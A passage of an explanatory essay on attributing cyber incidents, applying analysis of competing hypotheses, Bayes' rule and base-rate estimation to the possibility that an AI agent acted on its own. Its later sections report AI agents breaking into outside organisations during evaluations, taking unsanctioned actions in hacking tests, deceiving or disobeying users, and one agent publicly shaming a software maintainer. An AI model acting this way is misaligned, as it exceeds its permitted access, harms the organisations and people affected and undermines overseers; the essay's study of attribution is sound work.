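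The AI hypothesis is often in the same position as Acanda, because it can fit strange evidence better than its rivals but has far fewer precedents. Dhami and colleagues warned about unequal priors in a case where the priors ranged only from 5 to 45 percent. The priors for state hackers, ransomware gangs and an AI agent acting on its own probably differ much more, so leaving out base rates should cause larger errors.

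No published experiment seems to have tested this with an AI explanation on the list. Real analysts might behave differently from the trainees, because a runaway AI sounds improbable and membership of a small tribe doesn't. They might discount the AI explanation without prompting, perhaps too heavily, or find it so vivid that they forget how rare it has been. The tribes puzzle can't show which is more likely. It also included exact base rates, which nobody has for AI agents.

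Using the base rates didn't make the control group better at picking the right tribe, either. The population shares alone point to Dengo, so an analyst had to combine them with the traits to reach Conda. About two thirds of each group failed to do so.

### Vaguer evidence and a Bayesian alternative

Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel ran a test without them. They asked 227 Canadians with university degrees to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check finding that one answer was "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with reliability grades of the kind NATO uses. Participants first said what probability they took each phrase and grade to mean. The researchers could then work out what Bayes' rule implied given each person's own reading of the evidence.

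ACH brought people no closer to those answers. With or without it, they were too cautious. Their own figures implied probabilities that were on average 33 points away from 50 percent, but the answers they gave were only 13 points away. Zlotnick reported the same cautious updating from the Michigan experiments half a century earlier. The six cases also included mirror-image pairs, in which the same evidence pointed in opposite directions. People's answers to the two versions differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Agencies promote structured techniques partly because they expect them to make judgments more consistent, but here ACH, if it had any effect, made them less consistent.

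ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant's claim that has a 50 percent chance of being true is not evidence for or against the suspect, so it should get the same rating in both columns of the matrix. But people favoured whichever answer the informant had named, and the claim influenced them about a third as much as evidence they considered certain. People could easily give the same undue weight to an anonymous message saying that an AI agent had carried out an attack.

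If the trouble with ACH is that it ignores parts of Bayes' rule, an obvious alternative is to take people through the rule. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into its separate factors. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with clues that repeated one another. When the researchers made the repetition more obvious, ACH users became even more likely to count the clues separately. ACH also made people's probabilities less coherent, meaning less consistent with basic rules such as adding up to 100 percent.

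Teaching has had better results than forms. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts a brief lesson in laying out a problem as a tree of counts. For the tribes puzzle, such a tree might start with 1,000 people, of whom 50 are Acanda (5 of them under 40) and 450 are Dengo (405 of them under 40). The tree includes the base rate, so it is hard to leave out. After the lesson, the analysts' probabilities followed Bayes' rule more closely, and the share who always chose the category they had rated more probable rose from 53 to 83 percent. But Mandel tested them immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted until they were back at work.

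### The defence of structured techniques

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the tribes puzzle removed most of the difficulties the method is meant to address. It supplied every explanation and all the evidence, with exact figures for both. Investigators of a real intrusion may not have thought of the right explanation or collected the log that would settle the matter. A procedure that makes them list more possibilities and look for missing evidence could help them even if it doesn't improve scores on a puzzle. The puzzle may also have put ACH at an unusual disadvantage, because applying the method faithfully leads to a tie.

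Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no compelling reason to expect it to help with a messy one, where it might do even more harm. Their challenge is reasonable, but it isn't evidence. A checklist is most useful when there is a lot to forget, which wasn't true of the puzzle the analysts were given. Neither side has tested ACH on a realistic investigation with a known answer.

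The sample was also small. The data are compatible with ACH making analysts' errors anything from 11 points larger to 2 points smaller, so a slight benefit is possible, though a big one looks unlikely. Mandel is an author of four of the main studies, including both papers on the 50 analysts. Separate work by Whitesmith and by Maegherman and colleagues also found no benefit, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one group's methods.

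Another possible defence of ACH is that hardly anyone in these experiments really used it. Only 5 of the 25 trainees in the UK study ranked the tribes by the evidence against them, as they had just learned to do. Nineteen counted the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible. The study is therefore better evidence of what an agency gets from a half-day course than of how well ACH works exactly as Heuer wrote it, but the effect of the course is probably what a manager needs to know.

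The strongest support for ACH comes from the trainees' written work. Those who used ACH considered more of the evidence, and far more of them asked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed. Accuracy scores can miss the value of these habits, especially when a colleague will review the work. The claim that ACH makes reasoning transparent is harder to defend. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently from item to item, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, which makes the matrix much less useful to a reviewer.

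Heuer also recommended ACH for teams, but there is almost no evidence that it helps them. In one study, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH, so there were no groups without it for comparison. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of group but was stronger when the members started out with similar beliefs, which supports choosing team members with different beliefs more than it supports using ACH.

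In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock say that many agencies are probably wrong to fall back on the view that an imperfect structured technique is better than nothing. The experiments don't prove this about ACH, since most of the differences in accuracy were too small to be sure of, but they leave no basis for assuming that the matrix is harmless. A cautious team could drop the scoring and keep the parts that seem to help, such as listing all the evidence and testing assumptions.

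### Language models with the same techniques

AI agents can apply structured techniques too. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 988 cases rebuilt from scientific papers, financial reports and accident investigations, with the conclusions removed. Of these, 146 concerned IT failures and 103 concerned safety investigations. The models had to propose explanations worth investigating. Another model compared their answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its judgments into ratings. Human experts made 1,500 such comparisons, and their judgments ranked the models in almost the same order.

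Each model answered both directly and with structured techniques. With the techniques, it first chose from 12, including ACH, structured brainstorming and building a chronology, and passed the results of each step on to the next. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. For comparison, when the models answered directly, the best was rated about 360 points above the worst.

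Kimi K2.5 had been the weakest of the 15 models and Claude Opus 4.6 one of the strongest. This resembles Karvetski and Mandel's suggestion that ACH may help the worst human analysts and harm the best ones most, because it takes their attention away from the problem. But the pattern doesn't hold across all the models, as the correlation between a model's original strength and its gain was only −0.10.

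The researchers name "candidate compression" as one way the techniques did harm. As the term suggests, good explanations can drop out as the work moves from step to step. In attribution, an unusual explanation such as the AI hypothesis might be dropped first. The experiment can't isolate the effect of ACH, because the models could combine it with other techniques. It also measured how good the proposed explanations looked, not whether they included the true cause. Stronger models have come out since, so the individual gains and losses may be out of date.

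### Adjusting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues got their best results by leaving the analysts alone and correcting their numbers afterwards. They did this in two steps.

They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, changing them as little as possible (measured by the sum of the squared changes). For example, if an analyst gave the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 120, each figure would drop by 5 points. This adjustment cut the average error from 23 points to 15. It helped the ACH group most, because their totals were furthest from 100, and the two groups were then about equally accurate.

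The researchers then averaged the adjusted figures across analysts, tribe by tribe. With all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61 percent below where it started. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts, so even a small team could benefit. Karvetski and colleagues also found large gains from adjusting and averaging. In their experiment, the averages were more accurate when they used the judgments people had made before applying ACH.

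The 61 percent overstates how much the analysts knew. Averaging reduced the error of random answers by about as much, because the average of many random answers is close to 25 percent for each tribe, which is a fairly good answer to this puzzle. An error of 9 points is also hardly better than the 9.5 an analyst could have got by copying the population shares. But averaging did bring out some real knowledge. The larger the group of analysts, the better their average ranked the tribes, and this didn't happen with random answers.

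The adjustment can rule out an improbable explanation entirely. Say an analyst gives a state 60 percent, criminals 50, a malfunction 25 and AI 5, which adds up to 140. Taking 10 points off each would leave AI at −5, so the closest valid set of figures is about 48, 38, 13 and 0. Dividing every figure by 1.4 instead gives 43, 36, 18 and 4 (they add up to 101 because of rounding). This simpler method is clearly the better choice for attribution, and it was also slightly more accurate in the tribes experiment, with an error of 13 points.

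Neither step can correct a prior that everyone has wrong. Let *x* be the right probability for an explanation, *b* the error that all *n* analysts share, and *e*ᵢ the extra error of analyst *i*. The average of their judgments is

$$\bar{y} = x + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the individual errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the last term shrinks as the group grows, but the shared error *b* stays the same size. Suppose three analysts all start by treating AI as one of four equally likely explanations, and end up giving it probabilities of 28, 35 and 30 percent, an average of 31. If a better prior would have led them to 2 percent, the average is still 29 points too high, and their agreement may make them more confident in that estimate.

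Adjustment removes the shared error of rating every explanation too high, because the total then exceeds 100. It may miss a mistaken prior, which moves probability from one explanation to another and can leave the total at 100. The same is true if all the analysts share the opposite assumption, that AI agents never act without direction. Adding more analysts from the same background would not help.

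A record of past judgments and their outcomes could reveal an error that analysts share. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were systematically underconfident, and that making the forecasts more extreme corrected much of this. They could work out how large the adjustment should be because they knew what had happened. Attribution teams have almost no solved cases involving AI agents to compare their judgments with.

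## How a very low prior changes the conclusion

ACH ranked AI first as the cause of the failure at the defence logistics network, because none of the four facts counted against it. The ranking can change once the team considers how rare such incidents have been. The team then needs a prior for each explanation, and it needs to say how probable each fact would be if that explanation were true. These figures, like the incident, are invented:

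| Evidence | State | Criminals | Malfunction | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Movement between networks with valid stolen credentials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 2. No ransom demand or data sale after ten days | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3. Thousands of short automated actions around the clock | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4. Advanced methods spent on a target of little value | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
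| **All four together** | **0.0045** | **0.001** | **0.0015** | **0.2025** |

The table assumes that ten days of silence would follow only one criminal intrusion in ten. A malfunction almost never looks like the use of stolen credentials, but the figure is 0.01 rather than 0 because investigators sometimes misread a badly configured account. The bottom row multiplies the figures in each column, which is valid only if the facts are independent under each explanation.

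The evidence is 45 times as probable under the AI explanation as under the state explanation (0.2025 / 0.0045). The automated actions contribute a factor of 4.5 and the low-value target a factor of 10. The first two facts don't affect the ratio, because they are equally probable under both explanations.

Say the team gives AI a prior of 1 in 100 and splits the remaining 99 percent between a state, criminals and a malfunction in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. (Choosing that first number is a hard problem in itself.) The full calculation is:

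| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.495 | 0.0045 | 0.0022275 | 46% |
| Criminals | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.0002970 | 6% |
| Malfunction | 0.198 | 0.0015 | 0.0002970 | 6% |
| AI | 0.01 | 0.2025 | 0.0020250 | 42% |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.0048465** | **100%** |

Each posterior is that row's product divided by the total, so for AI it is 0.002025/0.0048465, or 42 percent. A state is still slightly more probable, despite evidence that favours AI by 45 to 1. Other priors for AI give very different answers:

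| Prior for AI | State | Criminals or malfunction | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 20% | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 4% | 79% |
| 1 in 4, with all four explanations equal | 2% | 1% | 97% |

ACH ranks the explanations the same way in every row. Under Bayes' rule, AI is a more probable explanation than a state only if its prior is above about 1 in 91. The last row treats the four explanations as equally common, as a team effectively does when it reads the ACH ranking as a ranking of probabilities. Two analysts could agree on all 16 figures for the evidence and still report probabilities of 0.7 percent and 79 percent for AI because they started from different priors.

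### When states and criminals use agents too

The figures for the evidence are also guesses, so Zlotnick recommended running the calculation several times with different sets of them. The figure for automated actions is an obvious one to vary. The team assumed that only one in five state or criminal operations would show automated actions around the clock. If states and criminals now give most of their work to AI agents, the figure for both could be nine in ten, the same as for AI. The evidence would then favour AI over a state by only 10 to 1. With a prior of 1 in 100 for AI, the posterior for AI would fall from 42 to 15 percent, and the posterior for a state would rise from 46 to 73 percent.

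The AI column needs the same scrutiny, because nobody knows how often an agent acting on its own would use advanced methods on a worthless target. If the answer is one time in ten rather than one in two, the posterior for AI falls from 42 to 13 percent, even with the original figures for everything else.

### When two clues are partly the same clue

The automated actions and the low-value target are probably not independent if a state was responsible. A government that uses an agent is more likely to produce nonstop activity. It is also more likely to spend advanced methods on a minor target, because an agent makes skill cheap. Imagine 1,600 state operations, 200 of which use agents:

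| State operations | Total | Nonstop automation | Advanced methods on a poor target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With agents | 200 | 180 | 50 | 45 |
| By hand | 1,400 | 140 | 30 | 3 |
| **All** | **1,600** | **320** | **80** | **48** |

These totals match the original figures, since 320 out of 1,600 is 0.2 and 80 out of 1,600 is 0.05. Multiplying the two gives 0.01, or 16 operations with both clues, but 48 operations have both, which is 0.03. The AI column doesn't need the same correction, because under the AI hypothesis an agent is always at work. The probability of both clues there is still 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.45/0.03, which favours AI over a state by 15 to 1 rather than the 45 to 1 that multiplying 0.2 by 0.05 would give. With a prior of 1 in 100, the posterior for AI is 22 percent. If the low-value target added no evidence beyond the automated actions,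 the ratio would be 4.5 to 1 and the posterior 8 percent.

Zlotnick found that clues can be independent under one hypothesis and linked under another, often because a broad hypothesis contains several versions. His example is a large country that moves troops towards a small neighbour's border. After weeks of threats and military alerts, analysts who doubt there will be an invasion expect intimidation rather than calm, and intimidation would also involve troops. The troop movements therefore hardly change the odds of an invasion, although they look like an obvious warning in hindsight. In the logistics case, if the attacker was a state, the automated actions make it more likely that it was using agents, which makes the low-value target less surprising.

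### The case for a low prior

When a cause is very rare, even a sign that looks like strong evidence of it will usually have a more common cause. Suppose a sign appears in 90 percent of incidents that an AI system caused on its own and in 1 percent of all others, and that AI causes 1 incident in 10,000. Among a million incidents, AI causes 100, and 90 of those show the sign. The sign also appears in 9,999 of the other 999,900 incidents. An analyst who blames AI whenever the sign appears is right in 90 of 10,089 cases, or about 0.9 percent of the time.

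Doctors face the same problem in cancer screening. Mandel describes a breast cancer test whose positive results are right only about 8 percent of the time, because few of the women who take it have the disease. When a researcher gave 100 physicians this problem in 1982, 95 of them gave answers roughly ten times too high.

Mandel thinks the inverse fallacy explains such answers better than simple neglect of the base rate does. An attribution team would commit this fallacy by reading "90 percent of runaway agents do this" as "this is 90 percent likely to be a runaway agent".

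Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the main limit on how well a system can detect intrusions. They also limit the usefulness of the invented sign. If it appeared in every AI case instead of 90 percent of them, an analyst who blamed AI whenever the sign appeared would still be right only 1 percent of the time. If it appeared in 0.1 percent of other incidents instead of 1 percent, the analyst would be right 8 percent of the time. Investigators would therefore gain more by learning what else produces the sign than by finding a more sensitive test for AI.

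A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 45 percent. The example's prior of 1 in 10,000 is for incidents in general, and it may be too low if a team has already ruled out the ordinary causes of a case.

### The case against an extreme one

However low the prior is, it shouldn't be zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed adding this requirement to the rules of Bayesian reasoning and called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The rule doesn't cover matters of logic that a calculation can settle, such as the millionth digit of pi.

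Lindley's example shows how an analyst can break the rule without noticing. A scientist assumes that each entry in a sequence of zeros and ones is random, with an even chance of either. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next entry an even chance of being a one, because the model rules out any pattern. An investigator who assumes that a person directs every intrusion will likewise treat each odd detail as a fact about an unusual person, and will never conclude from such details, however many there are, that no person directed the intrusion.

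A zero in the evidence table causes the same problem. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Schweitzer's account of the CIA's use of the method in the 1970s, advises replacing any zero with a very small number. If the logistics team had put the probability of the stolen credentials at 0 under the malfunction explanation, that explanation would have stayed at 0 even after an administrator admitted setting up the account by mistake.

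A tiny prior can work almost like a prior of zero. A team that starts at 1 in 100 needs two independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the explanation by 10 to 1, to reach about even odds. A team that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs four, and one that starts at 1 in a million needs six. Few investigations find six independent clues that strong. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) uses the term "tenacious Bayesian" for someone who updates correctly but changes their mind slowly because their prior is so lopsided. Such a person may be hard to tell from a stubborn one. Still, Lindley points out that two people who both follow Cromwell's rule will eventually agree, given suitable data.

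### Doubting a report without counting the prior twice

An analyst who starts with a low prior for AI involvement will doubt a report that an AI agent was responsible, and often should. The probability that the report is true depends on that prior, but the report's likelihood ratio should not, so the analyst has to assess the two separately.

The logistics team starts with a prior of 1 in 1,000, which the four facts raise to 6.6 percent. An engineer at a supplier then says that one of the firm's agents was using the stolen credentials that night. The team judges this statement 20 times as probable if AI was responsible as if it wasn't, based on how often engineers misread such logs. The posterior rises to 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent chance that AI wasn't responsible already reflects the low prior. If an analyst objects that runaway agents are so rare that the engineer must be mistaken,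 and cuts the ratio from 20 to 2, the posterior is only 12 percent, because the analyst has used the low prior twice.

The analyst could have had good reasons to lower the ratio, such as if the engineer had often been wrong before or if the supplier would gain from blaming software. Zlotnick insisted that a rating of a source's reliability should rest on facts like these and never on the content of the report. An analyst who lets their opinion of the hypothesis affect the rating is reasoning in a circle.

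Zlotnick had in mind the Cuban refugees who said they had seen missiles near Havana in 1962. There was some reason to doubt them, since agents and refugees had made more than 200 such reports before that year and aerial photography had confirmed none. But analysts who doubted a new report may have done so mainly because they couldn't believe that the Soviet Union would send missiles. Zlotnick proposed leaving open whether such reports were true and asking only how much more likely unconfirmed stories of this kind would be if missiles were on the way than if they weren't. A hundred reports can then count for more than one, without the analyst first having to decide whether missiles are on the way.

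Sometimes the rarity of a message is itself a good reason for doubt. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. The request is so improbable that the recipient may suspect a scam. They show that this can be ordinary Bayesian reasoning by someone who isn't sure where the message came from. In their model, the probability of receiving the message under a given hypothesis is

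$$\tau\sigma + (1-\tau)\rho$$

where *τ* is the degree of trust in the source, *σ* is the probability of the message if the source is what it seems, and *ρ* is its probability if the source is something else.

Suppose an email from a supplier's account says that the supplier's agent caused the outage. Companies rarely admit such things, so a genuine account would send this email with a probability of 0.009 if the claim were true and 0.0001 if it were false, a ratio of 90 to 1. The team is 90 percent sure that the account is genuine. If it isn't, a hoaxer would send the email with a probability of 0.02 whether or not the claim is true. Taking both possibilities into account, the probability of the email is 0.0101 if the claim is true and 0.00209 if it is false, so the ratio is only about 5 to 1. A routine log entry with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 also has a ratio of 90 to 1, but the same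 doubts about its source would reduce that only to about 74 to 1.

The team sets *τ* before it considers what the email says about AI. The calculation will then lower the team's trust in the account, and the team can use the lower figure when the next email arrives. It shouldn't put that figure back into the calculation for the first email.

An analyst who repeatedly discounts evidence can miss the truth almost as surely as one who starts with a prior of zero. *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (2022) notes that discounting data isn't irrational in itself, but that it can preserve a belief against a lot of contrary evidence. Suppose the prior for a hostile AI is 1 in 1,000 and five independent reports each deserve a likelihood ratio of 10. The posterior should then be about 99 percent, but an analyst who treats each report as probably mistaken and gives it a ratio of 1.5 ends up below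 1 percent.

People can also count a prior twice when they add a case to the historical record. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, told 255 people about two nations that had each tested six missiles. One had succeeded once and the other four times. Another missile then exploded on their border, and nobody knew which nation had launched it. The researchers calculated an 80 percent chance that it came from the more successful nation. But either nation could have launched it, so people should have raised their estimates of both nations' success rates.

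In the group that answered no extra question about the source, 35 percent raised only the more successful nation's rate, as if they knew it was responsible. Another 12.5 percent raised both rates but raised that nation's more. Dewitt and colleagues count this as an error too, which they call double updating because people use their prior to interpret the evidence, then treat the interpretation as new evidence for the prior. The second result is less convincing because, if every success rate is equally likely at the outset, the correct increases for the exact figures participants saw are about 3.0 percentage points for the more successful nation and 2.4 for the other.

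Investigators who can't identify an intruder may attribute the incident to a state because AI cases are rare. This could easily distort the record of security incidents. If a database then lists the incident as a confirmed state operation, AI cases will look even rarer to the next team. Recording an 80 percent probability of a state and a 20 percent probability of an AI would avoid this.

### When CIA analysts had to state their priors

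Zlotnick's Cuban missile study shows how slowly ordinary intelligence moves a starting estimate. One item combined hints from Cuban sources that the island would soon have new military capabilities. The simulated analysis gave it a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favour of missiles and a reliability of 0.5. Another item covered friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union. It had a ratio of 1 to 1.2, slightly against missiles, and a reliability of 0.8. For reports that might be pure invention, the CIA's formula raised the ratio to the power of the reliability. This changes the two ratios to about 1.22 and 0.86, which together raise the odds of missiles by only 6 percent.

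The Cuban study used old evidence, but the agency also tried the method on a current question. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes an experiment with six senior analysts in 1969, when some intelligence officers were warning that the Soviet Union would soon attack China. On 30 August the six gave the probability of an attack in September as 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 percent. Moving an analyst from 20 to 85 percent would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 23. If one analyst gave the hostile-AI explanation a prior of 1 in 10,000 and another gave it 1 in 20, moving the first to the second's prior would take a ratio of more than 500.

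Each week the analysts listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged these into one list without duplicates. Each analyst then judged how probable each event would be if an attack was coming and if one wasn't, and a version of Bayes' rule updated that analyst's own starting figure. The analysts also gave a new intuitive estimate every week. The calculated probability was always below the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and always above it for the other, who had started at 85 percent.

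The Soviet Union didn't attack, so the calculation did better for five analysts and worse for the sixth. This is weak evidence for the method, because any method that lowered the estimates would have done better. Fisk was more impressed by what he called an accounting system. Before the experiment, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether they were right. The experiment's records showed, for instance, that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking was irrelevant and another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war.

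By the mid-1970s the CIA was using Bayes' rule in regular reports on the risk of war in the Middle East and elsewhere. Analysts in the Middle East project generally started with a probability of 70 to 95 percent that no major hostilities were planned in the next 30 days. In Schweitzer's example, an analyst starts with a 10 percent probability that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99 percent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it is not, so the probability of a planned attack rises only to 12 percent.

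Some analysts disliked where the calculation was heading and chose figures to change the result. This was rare, and the organisers nearly eliminated it by removing names from the calculated charts and giving analysts a separate chart for their hunches. An attribution team could be tempted to do the same if its members already have strong views about AI.

The reports were right that no war was coming, but this was an easy success because the starting figures for that outcome were so high. Schweitzer acknowledged that it would be hard to know the method's predictive value until one of the feared events occurred. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether analysts starting from a low prior would have recognised a rare event in time.

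The broader push to put numbers on intelligence judgments faded in the late 1970s. In *If the Weatherman Can*, Marchio (2014) attributes this partly to the departure of the senior officials who had demanded more precision, and partly to fears that percentages would look more exact than the evidence justified. One CIA employee took a course that included Bayesian analysis, then returned to an office that had no interest in using it.

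## Setting a prior when there is little or no precedent

The answer in the logistics case depended heavily on the prior for AI, and the team had no count of past cases to support any of the figures it tried. An empty record shows only that the rate has been too low to produce a case among the incidents people have studied. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance will usually not occur in 100 tries, so saying that an AI system has never done this is not enough to set the prior.

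### Estimating a rate from no cases

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a standard way to handle this in the eighteenth century. If investigators have explained *n* incidents and found a particular cause in *s* of them, his rule of succession puts the probability that the next incident has that cause at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule starts by treating every possible rate, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally probable. At a rate of *p*, the chance of finding no cases among *n* incidents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so high rates soon become hard to believe. Weighting each rate by that chance and taking the average gives

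$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

With no AI cases among 1,000 incidents, the estimate is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. If one of the 1,000 turns out to be an AI case, the estimate becomes 2/1,002, or about 0.2 percent. The first confirmed case roughly doubles the prior, and a second would raise it by about another 50 percent.

The size of that jump depends on Laplace's starting assumption, which gives any cause a probability of 50 percent before anyone has looked at an incident. A common alternative adds half a case to the record instead of a whole one. It gives a prior of 0.05 percent with no cases and 0.15 percent with one, so the first case triples the prior. When there are several explanations, the usual version of the rule adds one imaginary case to each, so splitting AI into two explanations again inflates its prior.

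Statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the rate of a kind of case that has not appeared among *n* incidents. The limit is the rate *p* at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 1,000 incidents the limit is about 0.3 percent, three times Laplace's estimate. An analyst with this record can fairly dismiss a rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 500.

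### Why an empty record can mislead

Both rules make three assumptions that are doubtful for AI: that the rate has stayed constant, that past cases are comparable to the new one, and that investigators would have recognised the cause if it had been there.

The rate can't have been constant, because until recently no AI agent could break into anything. Suppose the 1,000 incidents span ten years and only 50 of them happened after capable agents came into use. The other 950 are almost no evidence about agents. With no cases among 50, Laplace's rule gives 1.9 percent and the rule of three gives a limit of about 6 percent. Both are roughly 20 times the earlier figures.

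Failure to recognize an AI cause may be the bigger problem. If investigators would identify one only one time in five, the 1,000 incidents count as only 200, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. In one case, the security company could prove that attackers had used AI only because they left their development tools on a device it could examine, and it thinks AI assistance leaves no visible trace in many incidents. This evidence concerns people using AI as a tool, but an agent acting alone would be at least as easy to miss.

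Cases can go unrecognised, as they did in 2026. On 23 June, Bollinger and colleagues correctly wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of the kind they were studying. Within a month, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's Claude models had also broken into outside organisations in January and April, but nobody knew. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. It notified three organisations in July, and according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. An analyst who used Laplace's rule in June would have entered a count of zero when the true count was already at least two.

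### Which past cases are comparable?

A base rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases an analyst treats as comparable. The failure at the logistics network belongs to many such sets at once, and each gives a different prior. These counts are invented, but the differences between them are realistic:

| Reference class | Explained cases | Caused by AI acting alone | Laplace's estimate |
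|---|---|---|---|
| All serious cyber incidents | 5,000 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Incidents in which an AI agent did the technical work | 300 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Incidents at AI developers | 60 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Incidents with no plausible human motive | 20 | 1 | 9.1% |

The highest estimate is about 90 times the lowest. No fact makes one of these classes the correct one, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. The broad class has many cases, but most are nothing like the logistics failure. The cases in the narrow classes are more similar to it, but there are so few that reclassifying one can change the estimate a great deal.

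Runaway agents come from AI developers and testers, but their victims may be anyone, so a reference class defined by the victim's line of business would miss some incidents. Besides Hugging Face, the organisations that AI agents reached in 2026 included three that a class limited to AI developers would leave out: a company whose name matched a fictional target, a security firm that automatically installed a malicious package, and a company that an agent found by scanning roughly 9,000 targets.

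The class of incidents with an AI operator is useful only when investigators already know that an agent did the work. Even then, the available figures are hard to combine. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned because people were using Claude for cyberattacks. It chose them from its misuse investigations because it had enough detail on them, so the sample could hardly have contained a runaway agent. It also counted accounts, and one account can be responsible for many attacks. Both problems weaken the prior of around 1 percent that comparing the known runaway cases with those 832 accounts would suggest.

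An analyst puzzled by a case will be most tempted to use the last class, incidents with no plausible human motive, but "no plausible motive" may only mean that nobody has thought of one yet. Using this class can also lead to double counting. The logistics team already treats the low-value target and the missing ransom demand as evidence, so it can't also use them to choose the reference class. Suppose all the cases in this class that AI didn't cause were state operations, so that the prior odds of AI are 1 to 10. The stolen credentials and the automated actions then favour AI by 4.5 to 1, which gives a posterior of 31 percent. If the team multiplies in the other two facts as well, the ratio becomes 45 to 1 and the posterior 82 percent, because it has counted the absence of a motive twice.

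The team can start from a broad class and use every unusual feature of the case as evidence, or start from a narrow class and not count the features that define it as evidence. Both methods are consistent, and with accurate figures they lead to the same answer. Starting broad is usually safer, because it keeps the unusual features in the table, where colleagues can challenge them.

### The counts that now exist

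Several organisations have published figures that an analyst might use as a base rate. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched the social media platform X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems deceiving or disobeying people, and reported the results in *Scheming in the wild*. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers what agents did during hacking tests there in July 2026. Anthropic has published two reviews of its own records. Meta confirmed one incident, which Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, looked for AI agents among real attackers.

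| Source | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 incidents | 183,420 posts that passed a first screening | 1 in 263 |
| AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 test runs | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| Meta | 1 incident | Not published | Unknown |
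| Reworr and Volkov | 8 possible AI agents | 8,130,731 attempted attacks | 1 in 1 million |

None of these rates is calculated per serious security incident, so none is a prior for the logistics case or for a state-level incident (grave enough for one government to blame another).

#### Public transcripts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Their search terms required a mention of AI, a word suggesting deception or shock, and an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95 percent of the posts, and a stronger one scored the rest from 0 to 9 for how convincingly they showed scheming or related behaviour. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents scored 5 or more. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent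 offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming the maintainer after he rejected it.

The rate of 1 in 263 is therefore the share of suspicious-looking posts that held up. Nobody knows how many conversations with AI systems took place over those five months, so the study can't show how often these systems misbehave. Its trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts passing the first screening rose 1.7-fold. More users and more capable agents could both account for this, and some screenshots may be fake despite the researchers' precautions. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with a constant rate.

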